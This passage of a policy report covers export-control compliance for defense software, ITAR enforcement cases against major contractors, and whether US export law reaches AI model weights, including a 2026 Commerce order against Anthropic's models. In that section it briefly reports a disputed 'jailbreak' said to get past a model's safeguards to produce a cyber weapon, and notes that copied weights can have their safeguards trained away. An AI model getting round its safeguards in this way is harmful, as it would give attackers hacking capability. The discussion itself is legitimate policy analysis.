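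A log is most useful when the people it covers cannot edit it. The contractor could send a copy of each day's log to the Ohio company, which would make later deletions obvious. Logs can also help detect misuse, where Golden Sentry is weak, because a program, unlike a rifle, can record what it is used for, such as which radar it is connected to and when. But these records could reveal how the Italian air force operates. F-35 partners have objected to sending similar information to the United States, so Italy might accept logs that stay in Italy and that American officials can read only during a visit.

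**Audit rights.** None of the six clauses that the ITAR requires in the Italian agreement lets the Ohio company search the contractor's computers. The company would have to negotiate that right in its separate business contract, and should do so before signing, while the contractor still wants the deal. The right should cover backups and subcontractors. The company probably still couldn't search the air force's own networks.

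**Version control and marked copies.** The company can record which version it sent to whom and make each recipient's copy slightly different, for example by changing the order of some functions. If a copy appeared for sale online, the company could use these differences to identify whose copy it was. A recipient who obtained two copies could compare them to find the differences and perhaps remove them. The company also couldn't tell from the differences whether the recipient had leaked its copy or been hacked.

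Asking the contractor to delete old versions is sensible, but its written confirmation is weak evidence that it has done so, because nobody can inspect every drive where a file might have been saved.

**Updates and support.** The supplier can also use the bug fixes the contractor needs to help find or disable unauthorized copies. The Ohio company could ask for a list of every installation before it releases a bug fix, and build each fix so that it runs only on those radars. An unauthorized user would be left with an old version whose faults became more troublesome over time. Support requests may also point to unauthorized use. If the contractor asked why the program failed on a radar not listed in the agreement, the company would have reason to ask why it was installed there.

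This influence has limits. Withholding a fix would punish the Italian air force for the contractor's mistake and might leave a gap in NATO's air defenses. It would not matter to a foreign intelligence service that wanted the program only to learn how to jam the radar. Manuals give the supplier even less influence, because a copy remains useful for as long as the radar stays in service.

Software comes closest to being a countable object when it runs only inside a particular piece of hardware. If the Ohio company encrypted its program so that it worked only in a sealed processor, inspectors could count processors and check seals, much as they do with missiles. They would rely on the anti-tamper protection to keep the program inside. Repairs would also be harder for the contractor, and the method would not protect what the company's engineers had already explained in a training course.

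## What enforcement cases show about compliance

Companies report most ITAR violations themselves, so enforcement cases mainly show what large contractors found when they searched their own files.

### From discovery to settlement

The Ohio company's lawyers must now decide whether to tell DDTC about the Indian engineer's password to the old build server. DDTC encourages such disclosures under section 127.12 of the ITAR, and disclosing can reduce any penalty if the government hasn't already learned much the same facts from someone else. The company would send a short first notice, then normally have 60 days to explain what the data was, who could open it, how this happened and what it has changed.

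Section 126.1 requires anyone who knows of a transfer to a proscribed country to tell DDTC immediately, so the company's disclosure would have been mandatory rather than voluntary if the engineer had been Chinese. All five corporate cases below involved China.

DDTC usually closes disclosures without a penalty. It receives hundreds of them a year, while the State Department publicly settles only a handful of cases.

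If DDTC decides to seek a penalty, it sends the company a **proposed charging letter**, which lists the alleged violations and the factors for and against leniency. Boeing's letter stayed confidential until State announced the settlement, according to Clifford Chance's *Sky-High Penalty* (2024). A company that refuses to settle can receive a formal charging letter and take the case to an administrative law judge, though few do. The company has 30 days to answer the formal letter, and State treats a failure to answer as an admission, as the US Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter* to Boeing explains. Negotiations can outlast the legal deadline for bringing charges, so Boeing and RTX both agreed to extend it, and State counted this in their favor.

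Enforcement cases usually end in a **consent agreement**, in which the company accepts a fine and a set of corrective measures. State often suspends part of the fine on condition that the company spends the money on compliance. RTX, for example, had to pay $34 million of its $200 million fine within ten days and $33 million on each of the next two anniversaries, and could spend the other $100 million on its own compliance work.

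BAE Systems, Inc. must employ a special compliance officer from outside the company for at least 24 months to oversee corrective measures (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026). GE Aerospace must let State Department officials review its sites and must check the classification of all its hardware, software and technical data (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *$36 million penalty compliance measures imposed for export violations*, 2026). Boeing had to pay for two outside audits (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *$51 million fine compliance measures imposed for export violations*).

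The maximum penalties are much higher than the fines companies have paid:

| Type | Maximum for each violation |
|---|---|
| Civil | $1.2 million or twice the value of the transaction, in the 2024 letter to Boeing; the dollar figure changes with inflation |
| Criminal | $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| Debarment | A ban on ITAR business, generally for three years, which continues until State approves an application for reinstatement |

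Debarment could destroy a defense contractor, but State rarely uses it against a large one. BAE's British parent pleaded guilty in 2010 to a conspiracy that included export violations. State debarred it in 2011 and lifted the debarment at the same time, finding that the company had taken enough corrective steps, according to Foley & Lardner. The parent paid a $79 million penalty, the largest in State's history at the time.

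The Justice Department brings criminal cases, which require willful conduct, and a civil settlement with State does not prevent one. In October 2024, two months after RTX settled with State, its subsidiary Raytheon agreed to pay more than $950 million over bribery, fraud and export charges. Prosecutors had charged Raytheon with conspiring to violate the Arms Export Control Act by willfully leaving bribes out of its license applications. RTX's settlement with State concerned other conduct, and Asia Times saw no sign that State had referred that conduct to prosecutors.

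### Six cases

The cases below include the largest recent settlements, an older one about software, and one against individuals:

| Case | Period of conduct | Charges | Penalty | Destinations | Who brought it to light | Failures described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Technologies, June 2012 | Early 2000s onward | 576 | $55 million to State; over $75 million in all | China and others | The company, after an investor group asked questions | Wrong classification, weak control of data, unmanaged agreements |
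| Three former US intelligence personnel, 2022 | 2016–2019 | One each | Three-year debarment | United Arab Emirates | Not the three themselves | Work without a license, despite a warning |
| Boeing, February 2024 | 2013–2022 | 199 | $51 million, $24 million of it suspended | China, Russia and many others | Boeing | Open document library, misclassification, forged licenses, ignored provisos |
| RTX, August 2024 | 2017–2023 | 750 | $200 million, half suspended | China, Russia, Iran, Lebanon and others | RTX | Misclassification, laptops abroad, unmanaged approvals |
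| GE Aerospace, April 2026 | Six years | 116 | $36 million, half suspended | China and others | GE | Breached approvals, unreported changes to its registration |
| BAE Systems, Inc., August 2026 | 2019–2025 | 104 | $36 million, half suspended | China and seven others | BAE, for all but one charge | Poor procedures, inexperienced staff, weak tracking of approvals |

The charges vary widely in seriousness. GE's ranged from sending a Chinese supplier data on a military jet engine to failing to report changes to its registration with DDTC, according to Lexology's *GE Aerospace to pay $36m for alleged US export breaches* (2026).

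### Why the breaches happened

#### Misclassification

The most damaging errors in the RTX case came from people who had applied the wrong rules for years. Rockwell Collins, an aircraft electronics maker that later became part of RTX, classified certain circuit boards as EAR99. It sent Chinese companies the technical data they needed to make about 45 kinds of board, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' analyses. WTTL's *RTX* reports that thousands of Chinese-made boards went into American military aircraft, including Air Force One and the F-16. Some customers did not learn for years where the boards came from.

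State traced this to a "general misunderstanding" of the "specially designed" test. Before 2017, the work instruction for classifiers at United Technologies gave no guidance on release (b)(3), which covers items equivalent to commercial ones. At Raytheon, engineers who classified hardware had no specific guidance on the test until May 2018.

In another group of exports, Rockwell staff relied on a 2015 memorandum about selling some circuit assemblies commercially. No commercial product appeared, and an internal investigation later found that the staff had been wrong to rely on it. Before using such a document, a company should check that the project it describes was real and that the developers knew about it at the time.

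Boeing made similar errors with less sensitive items. It sent parts of the Apache helicopter's exhaust system abroad 14 times under Commerce Department authorizations, and its pilots twice carried Apache helmets to Qatar because someone had looked up the wrong part number. Keysight misclassified software and exported it to 17 countries, according to Williams Mullen's *Company Incurs $6 Million Penalty for Export of Controlled Software*.

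A technology control plan does not protect against misclassification, because it only enforces the classifications the company has already made. Classifications need a separate check, preferably by someone who did not make the original decision.

#### Unmanaged approvals

The State Department had approved much of the work in which Boeing broke the rules. One license for Israel barred technical data about upgrades to Apache helicopters, but Boeing supplied such data anyway, and Israel used it to add equipment to its fleet. A license for Japan barred any discussion of the functions Boeing had removed from the export version of a radar plane, but Boeing then sent Japan's air force operating and maintenance instructions for those functions.

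A third case involved Lebanese pilots who came to Washington state to train on a Boeing drone. The State Department had forbidden any discussion of a certain data link. The program manager emailed the person who registered the students to explain the limits of the training, but that person "failed to notice" the email, and the pilots learned about the link. The company had understood the restriction but had not made sure that the instructors knew what to leave out.

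Authorizations also lagged behind job changes. An Australian contract employee continued to receive classified data after moving to an employer that was not on the authorization. Boeing promised to apply for a new license that would add the employer, but it took more than seven months to submit the application, which omitted the employer.

In its own disclosures, BAE described the same weakness more generally, citing inadequate management of agreements, insufficient systems for tracking approvals, and inexperienced compliance staff (Lester 2026, *BAE Systems’ US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement*). The company performed defense services without authorization in France, Italy and Indonesia, and sent technical data to China 38 times. In 2023 one of its businesses sent a Chinese manufacturer data used in GPS satellite tracking, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad's *واشنطن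 تغرم أكبر شركة أسلحة بريطانية 36 مليون دولار*.

Many of these failures would be easy to prevent. The Ohio company could turn each proviso into an instruction for a named person and ask that person to confirm it before the first meeting or shipment.

#### Open repositories

More than half of Boeing's 199 charges involved one digital document library. Between 2013 and 2017, three employees in China downloaded controlled files from it 25 times. The files concerned the F-22, F-15 and F-18 fighters, the Apache helicopter, a radar plane and two missiles. Employees and contractors in 18 other countries made another 80 unauthorized downloads through 2018. US officials concluded that some of the exports to China had harmed national security.

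State did not explain in its letter why these people had access to the library, and it did not accuse them of stealing anything. They may have been searching for a document they needed at work. Boeing could count the downloads afterward, so the library must have kept some record of them, but the downloads had gone on for five years.

Restricting the library would not have stopped every leak. In October 2019 Boeing sent five engineers in India technical data about Air Force One, mixed in with a larger delivery that fell under the EAR. The company promised training and better procedures, but ten months later an employee forwarded an email with controlled attachments to two engineers at the same Indian center.

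#### Travel with laptops

RTX had a system for approving trips with sensitive data, but it depended on employees entering their destinations honestly. One employee took a laptop to Lebanon in 2020 and again in 2021, and left the country off the itinerary both times. The employee added Lebanon as "Luban" after one trip and "Liban" after the other, and the compliance team did not notice, according to Radical Compliance's *RTX Settles Huge Export Controls Mess* (2024). The laptop held data on three types of naval missile, and US officials found that exporting it had harmed national security.

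Another employee took a laptop containing data on the F-35 and three other fighters to St. Petersburg in 2021. This time the security software raised an alert, but staff dismissed it because a new tool had been producing false alarms about location. They blocked the employee's access nine days later. When a third employee tried to connect from Iran in 2019, the security team caught the attempt and froze the laptop, according to Breaking Defense's *State Department, RTX reach $200M settlement for export violations*.

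Even the successful alert in Iran came too late to prevent a violation, because files on the B-2 bomber and the F-22 were already in the country. Taking a laptop with no files on it would have prevented the violation.

#### Inherited faults

United Technologies bought Rockwell Collins in 2018 and merged with Raytheon in 2020 to form RTX. The State Department blamed most of RTX's violations on weaknesses in Rockwell's old compliance program. The errors were still causing exports long after the purchase. In January 2023, for example, RTX sent employees in Shanghai data on an F-22 display part that had been misclassified in 2018.

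State charged United Technologies in 2012 with failing to establish which rules governed its products, so the company should have known to look for the same mistake when it bought Rockwell six years later. Rockwell was making that mistake, and Radical Compliance asks why the review before the purchase did not uncover it. A buyer often has only a few weeks and limited access to technical files, so it may not be able to check thousands of classifications before it signs. It can still test a sample and stop foreign access to the most sensitive products until it has checked the rest.

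#### Intent

The State Department rarely accuses a large company of breaking the rules on purpose, but some individuals have broken them deliberately. A compliance specialist at a Boeing subsidiary forged five export licenses, which the company used for seven shipments of engine parts to Portugal and Turkey. Because the forger was the person whose job was to prevent unlicensed exports, a second person should be able to check each license against DDTC's own records.

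According to the State Department, trade compliance leaders at Raytheon and its missile division knew that staff were misapplying the (b)(3) release and did not take appropriate measures. This is worse than an engineer's honest mistake, but it does not show that anyone wanted China or any other country to receive the data.

The motive was clearer in the United Technologies case. Its subsidiary Pratt & Whitney Canada supplied engines for China's Z-10 attack helicopter, and an American sister company, Hamilton Sundstrand, modified the software that controlled them. The engine had civilian uses, but the modified software was a defense article and nobody had a license to send it to China. Prosecutors said Pratt & Whitney Canada hoped the project would open up a civilian helicopter market worth as much as $2 billion. United Technologies disclosed the exports in 2006, after an investor group asked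 whether the work was legal. In 2012 Pratt & Whitney Canada pleaded guilty to violating the Arms Export Control Act and making false statements.

The case of the three former intelligence personnel shows that people can violate ITAR without exporting a file. They had worked for CyberPoint, an American company that provided hacking services to the government of the United Arab Emirates under a technical assistance agreement. When the UAE government moved its contracts to an Emirati company, DarkMatter, they moved too. The US Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023) to one of them, Marc Baier, says the team continued to work in the same building and on the same terminals, according to the copy in a later court file. CyberPoint had warned Baier that he would need his own authorization, but he did not seek it.

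At DarkMatter, Baier created "zero-click" systems, which break into a device without its owner having to open a link. They could reach tens of millions of devices. The State Department treated the systems as intelligence software under Category XI(b) and said it would have refused a license for some of the work.

The case shows that an approval covers only the parties it names, so an engineer who changes jobs cannot keep relying on it. It also shows that a technology control plan can do little to control expertise. Even if CyberPoint locked its servers and warned its staff, it could not keep them from using what they knew.

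### What the public record leaves out

A company can report only the violations it detects. Boeing submitted 24 disclosures covering its charges, which suggests that it had people looking for problems. A small firm with no download records might have the same problems and never find them. Comparing the two firms by their disclosures alone would make Boeing look worse.

Outsiders occasionally reveal cases that companies did not report. A former quality-control manager at Swiss Automation, an Illinois parts maker, filed a whistleblower suit in 2022 that mainly alleged ITAR violations, according to Crowell & Moring. The case ended in a settlement with the Justice Department over cybersecurity requirements, so it would not appear in a count of the State Department's consent agreements.

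A company that discloses violations may not have looked for all of them. In at least two instances, RTX checked only active authorizations for breaches of their terms. It told State that it did not intend to review nearly 700 temporary import and export licenses that had expired in the previous five years, citing the low risk and the time required. RTX had also failed to keep complete ITAR records for some items because it thought the EAR applied, so State warned that there might be other, undisclosed violations.

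The number of charges is not a full count of violations. State estimated some of Boeing's violations from summaries, and said it would have charged more violations or proposed a higher penalty without the mitigating factors. Penalties are also negotiated rather than set by a public formula. GE and BAE each paid $36 million, although BAE faced 12 fewer charges and had one violation that it did not disclose.

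The average penalty per charge was about $256,000 for Boeing, $267,000 for RTX, $310,000 for GE and $346,000 for BAE. It was about $275,000 for Keysight, whose problem the government spotted. These figures don't suggest that disclosure lowers the penalty per charge. But disclosure may lead State to bring fewer charges, and the record doesn't show the charges it never brought.

The public also learns of these cases years after the violations. Boeing's library downloads ended in 2018 and State announced the settlement in 2024, so the charges are little evidence of whether the library was secure by 2024. State noted that most of the violations came before Boeing made numerous improvements to its compliance program in 2020.

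State announced the Precision Castparts settlement on October 7, 2024 (WorldECR, *State Department concludes $3m export violations settlement with Oregon firm*, 2024), and announced no other until GE's in April 2026. OpenSanctions, which copies DDTC's public list every day, still showed Precision Castparts and RTX as the newest additions on April 9. BAE's charges run to March 2025, so violations were still taking place during this 18-month gap, and the lack of settlements is not evidence of good compliance. State may have been short of staff, changed its priorities or needed longer to negotiate, but the settlements alone cannot show which.

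No published figure compares violations with the amount of legitimate work, either. With 750 charges, RTX's violation rate would be much higher if the company had made 10,000 transfers in that period than if it had made ten million.

### Whether penalties deter

Asia Times called RTX's $200 million fine "meaningless" for a company with annual revenue of about $69 billion. The fine equals roughly one day's sales, and RTX could spend half of it on its own compliance. The company had told investors what to expect in July 2024, a month before the announcement. RTX might have spent some of the compliance money anyway, which would make the real penalty even smaller.

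The history of RTX's predecessors supports this criticism. Raytheon and United Technologies had both signed earlier consent agreements, which ended in 2018 and 2016, but similar violations followed. In 2013, the State Department found that Raytheon had fixed problems in one business unit without checking whether others had them.

But a fine's deterrent effect depends on how the expected penalty compares with the gain from breaking the rules, so revenue is a poor measure of it. Many of these violations gained the company nothing. RTX did not profit when an employee took a laptop to St. Petersburg to visit a fiancée, and a larger fine would not have influenced the employee, who would not have had to pay it. A fine on the company can only work indirectly, by leading managers to spend more on training, software and staff.

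The State Department said RTX had invested heavily in compliance since its earlier agreements, and that this investment was "critical in identifying and remedying" the new violations. A company that improves its audits will find more problems at first, so repeated violations may partly reflect better detection. Better detection is a weaker explanation for errors that managers already knew about, such as the misuse of the (b)(3) release at Raytheon's missile division.

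The comparison is more worrying for violations that do make money. Pratt & Whitney Canada expected a market worth up to $2 billion, and the whole group paid about $75 million. Even if the company had been certain of getting caught, the fine would have been less than 4 percent of the sales it hoped for. The penalty was larger relative to sales in a recent case under the Commerce Department's rules. Bosch, the German engineering company, sold about $72 million of sensors and software to the Chinese firm Huawei and its affiliates without authorization, and paid $36 million, half the value of the sales. Holland & Knight (2026) describe the case as non-willful, and Bosch had disclosed it.

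The threat is probably greater for small firms. Noggle (2026), in *Do GE's ITAR Violations Expose a CMMC Blind Spot?*, argues that a main contractor like GE can absorb such a fine, while its subcontractors have much less room for error. A three-year debarment would matter more to a company with one defense product than to Boeing, which the Pentagon could not easily replace. State can threaten to debar a large contractor, but both sides know how disruptive that would be.

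Besides the penalty, a consent agreement gives an outside officer and State's reviewers access to the company for years, and the charging letter becomes public. In November 2026 the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank, cited GE's settlement in a shareholder proposal asking the board to report on how it oversees export controls (*Amid Nvidia Scandal, Shareholders Demand Answers From GE Aerospace Over Chinese Espionage*, 2026). GE's other shareholders may ignore a proposal from an advocacy group, but directors may take a public vote more seriously than an $18 million payment.

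The cases suggest that penalties give large contractors a reason to look for and report violations but do much less to prevent them. Raising fines sharply could even discourage reporting if companies came to see disclosing a violation as riskier than waiting for it to be discovered. It would be better to keep penalties moderate for mistakes that a company finds and fixes quickly, and reserve the highest ones for managers who knew of a problem and did nothing. The State Department could make this easier to judge by publishing each year how many disclosures it closed without a penalty and what caused the violations.

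## Whether US export law reaches frontier model weights

The weights of an AI model are a very large file of numbers. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer, much as the Polish air force can run the Ohio company's compiled tracker. Most customers of the leading AI companies never receive this file; they send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. Export law may treat a copy of the weights very differently from an answer, and the State and Commerce Departments start from different rules.

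### Weights under the Munitions List

The Munitions List has no entry specifically for AI model weights, so the ITAR controls them only if they fit an existing entry. Weights could count as software under the ITAR's broad definition, but they must also be connected to a weapon or another listed item. For most controlled software, that means being "directly related" to the item.

Suppose the Ohio company licenses a general-purpose model that can write code, translate and describe photographs. It trains a copy on drone footage until the copy can distinguish tanks from trucks, then installs it in the tracker. The copy is directly related to the drone because the drone now needs it to work as intended, but the original model is not. An air force's plan to use the original model to prepare a raid would not by itself change that.

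The company trains another copy on the radar program's design notes so that new engineers can ask it questions. This copy never runs on a weapon, but the notes are technical data, and the model might repeat them to anyone who asks. The company should treat these weights as technical data too, even though nobody could read the notes by looking at them. Testing could not easily prove that the model won't reveal the notes, because a fact missing from its answer to one question may appear in its answer to another.

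| Model | Probable position under the ITAR | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Not controlled | It has no direct relation to a listed item |
| Copy trained to find targets for the drone | Technical data | The drone depends on it |
| Copy trained on radar design notes | Technical data | It can pass on what the notes contain |
| General-purpose model with strong hacking skills | Uncertain | It may or may not be "specially designed" for intelligence work |

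The last model might fall under Category XI(b), which covers certain intelligence software. The State Department applied that entry to the "zero-click" hacking systems that Marc Baier built in the United Arab Emirates, and a model that finds unknown flaws and writes working attacks can do some of what those systems did. The model's developer could answer that the entry concerns the electromagnetic spectrum, which has little to do with the model. The developer could also use the "specially designed" releases that depend on what it intended, and an AI company that sells mainly to businesses should have dated plans to prove its intent. Its case would be much weaker for a version it developed for an intelligence agency.

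The State Department could settle the question by adding frontier weights to the US Munitions List, and the Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing such a designation. This would give controls on weights a firmer legal basis than anything the Commerce Department has tried. It would also be very disruptive, because the developer would need authorization for every foreign researcher who handled the weights and would have to consider each researcher's former citizenships. Running a copy on a server in London would require a license or an exemption.

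The ITAR can also apply to work with a model that is not itself controlled. If an AI company's engineers help the Italian air force adapt a general-purpose model to its radars, they are furnishing a defense service. If the copy trained on the design notes runs on a server in Ohio, an answer sent to an engineer in Italy can be an export of technical data even though the weights have not moved. The EAR does not control services as broadly. That gap became important when Commerce, rather than State, took responsibility for general-purpose models.

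### Commerce's classification for weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created the only US export classification written for model weights, 4E091, in January 2025, the last month of the Biden administration. It covered the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. In the EAR's numbering, E stands for technology and D for software, so the rule classified weights as technology, which companies may need a license to show to foreign nationals inside the United States.

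According to Mondaq, 4E091 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, including any later fine-tuning. It did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or supporting code. BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. The rule left out three kinds of weights:

- Published weights.
- The weights of a closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one, measured by training operations.
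- The weights of a closed model built from a published one, if the extra training stayed within 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the training total, whichever was higher.

Under the second exclusion, the threshold would have risen whenever someone published a larger model. That made sense, since withholding a model does little good if a foreign army can download a better one. But the number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. A smaller model trained on better data might be more useful to a hacker and still fall below the threshold. The Ohio company's target finder would probably have fallen far below it, so the model with the most obvious military use would have been covered by the ITAR but not by 4E091.

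A company needed a license to send 4E091 weights to any country, unless an exception applied. The main exception covered companies based in certain trusted countries, while applications for most other destinations faced a presumption of denial. The rule also applied to weights that a foreign company trained abroad on certain advanced chips subject to the EAR.

BIS was much less strict about foreign employees than the ITAR is. A company needed no license to give its "permanent regular employees" access to the weights in the United States if it or its parent was based in a trusted country. An Indian researcher on such a company's permanent staff could therefore have worked with the weights, whereas the Ohio company's Indian engineer needs a license to read the radar code. The exemption depended on the employer, much like the ITAR's exemptions for foreign partners' staff. It did not mention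 visiting researchers or short-term contractors.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months, but BIS did not enforce it, as Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) explained.

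On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about chips, formally removed 4E091 and the provision on weights trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Commerce therefore has no classification written for weights. Before the rule, it had restricted two AI models without using such a classification.

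### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards against misuse. Days later, on June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring an individual license for any export, reexport or transfer of either model, including deemed exports. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

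According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer (2026) reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
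|---|---|
| June 2 | An executive order creates a voluntary system for showing new models to the government before release |
| June 12 | Commerce sends the letter, and Anthropic shuts down both models |
| June 18 | Four House members from both parties ask Commerce for its legal and factual grounds |
| June 23 | Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sues the government |
| June 26 | Commerce lets listed organizations use Mythos 5 |
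| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown a "jailbreak," a way around Fable's safeguards, that could produce a working cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and repair its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find.

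Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for something it could previously export without one. The department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary license applications.

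The partial authorization of June 26 covered only Mythos 5. Lutnick said Commerce had assessed the risk of diversion and found appropriate safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption included foreign employees of the listed organizations and of Anthropic. This corrected a problem Rozenshtein had pointed out, that the order could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

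Four days later, Commerce dropped the license requirement for both models. Lutnick again cited an evaluation of diversion risks, in the statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The department did not concede that it had lacked authority. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not use the voluntary system. Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality.

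### Whether using a hosted model releases technology

Legion's staff in Canada used Fable by typing requests and reading the replies, and they never saw the weights. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and an ordinary export requires something controlled to leave the country. For the order to cover ordinary users, Commerce therefore has to identify what they received that counts as an export.

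Rozenshtein calls the weights themselves the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. But this reasoning applies only to people who can handle the file, such as some of Anthropic's engineers, and only if weights count as technology. If they are instead software in a form that only machines can use, they resemble a compiled program, which the EAR excludes from deemed exports. The letter E in 4E091 had classified weights as technology, and its removal leaves their classification less certain.

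Rozenshtein's second argument concerns the model's answers. The EAR controls information needed to develop or use other controlled items, which include some hacking tools. If Fable told a foreign user how to build such a tool, the answer might itself be controlled technology, and the user would clearly have received it. This is the government's best case for regulating a hosted model, because the answer actually crosses the border.

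It is much weaker as support for a ban on all foreign use. Lutnick's letter restricted the models without naming any type of answer, or any controlled item that the answers might help someone build. Most answers have nothing to do with hacking, so Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were so unreliable that only a complete ban could stop the dangerous ones, a point on which the two sides disagreed.

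Commerce could also point to distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model can do, access begins to look like a slow transfer. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing the model to a compiled program. Such a program can also be reverse engineered, yet the EAR does not treat showing it to someone as a deemed export of its source code. BIS also said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

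The Commerce Department's past statements support the critics. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of software as outside the rules when the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

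The two provisions Lutnick cited raise separate problems. One lets BIS require a license where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied equally to civilians in countries such as Norway. The other authorizes temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same statute requires. Kessler's testimony that there was no interagency review makes that question harder for Commerce to answer, though the department could reply that temporary controls do not have to wait for the full process.

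As the law is now worded, the critics are right about ordinary users, such as a Canadian lawyer who wants a contract summarized. But the government has a good argument about an employee who can copy the weights, and a fair one about a particular answer that helps someone build a controlled weapon.

The critics' reading does leave a gap. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights stay in the United States while the model's abilities are available worldwide. A hacker who gets a hosted model to write an attack has gained something dangerous without receiving any controlled file. Losing the weights would still be worse. A developer can monitor how people use its servers, tighten the safeguards and close accounts. Once someone has copied the weights, the developer can do none of this for the copy, and the new holder can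 train the safeguards away. A law that treated access and copying alike would put the same burden on two very different risks.

Treasury's sanctions powers might reach hosted models more directly, since its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. According to Harvard Law Review, those powers probably would not have supported this order. The statute that grants them protects "informational materials," and Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

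### Remote access to chips

The November 2026 rule that abolished 4E091 is also the best recent evidence of how Commerce interprets its powers over remote use. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but many rented time on them in data centers in Malaysia and other countries. The rule now requires a license to send such chips to a data center that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units on Commerce's scale of chip performance, equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

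The duty continues after delivery. If a data center in Malaysia bought its chips to serve local banks and later rented them to a Chinese AI company, BIS would treat the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia, even though no chip had moved. The ITAR's rule on retransfers works similarly. Data centers that already supply significant computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a license.

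WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside the EAR, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor told Congress that existing controls do not apply to remote access.

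BIS now also says that some of these rentals were already illegal. A 2023 rule barred exports of chips "for an entity" based in China, and BIS maintains that the phrase always covered a Chinese company that rented most of a foreign data center's computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the idea that the ban had existed all along without anyone noticing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable." Since BIS reads "for an entity" so broadly, it may well read "release" broadly too.

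The rule still depends on a physical object, the chip, which BIS controls by setting conditions on its use abroad. Running Fable on a server in Virginia would not involve an exported chip, so the rule offers little support for the June order.

US export law could still reach some AI models indirectly. Holland & Knight report that BIS counts computing power as supplied "for" a Chinese company if the data center's customer provides AI models to that company. A French AI developer that rented servers in Malaysia and sold model access to a Chinese company in Shanghai could therefore create a licensing problem for the data center. Commerce would restrict access to the model through the chips, without deciding whether the model or its weights are technology.

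### Published weights and free speech

Many developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Under the EAR, a developer can generally remove its own unclassified technology from control by publishing it without restrictions, and 4E091 did not cover published weights. Under DDTC's stricter reading of the ITAR, the Ohio company could not remove its target finder from control by posting the weights online.

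Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used the EAR's exclusion for published software because so many people had access to Fable. The argument seems weak for the weights because Anthropic had not released them. Legion argues in its lawsuit that Fable and its answers are informational materials. The protection for such materials limits the president's sanctions powers, but the EAR rests on a different statute without it.

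A rule against publishing weights would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints," rules that require permission before someone speaks. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that the government may still have good reasons to regulate what the code does.

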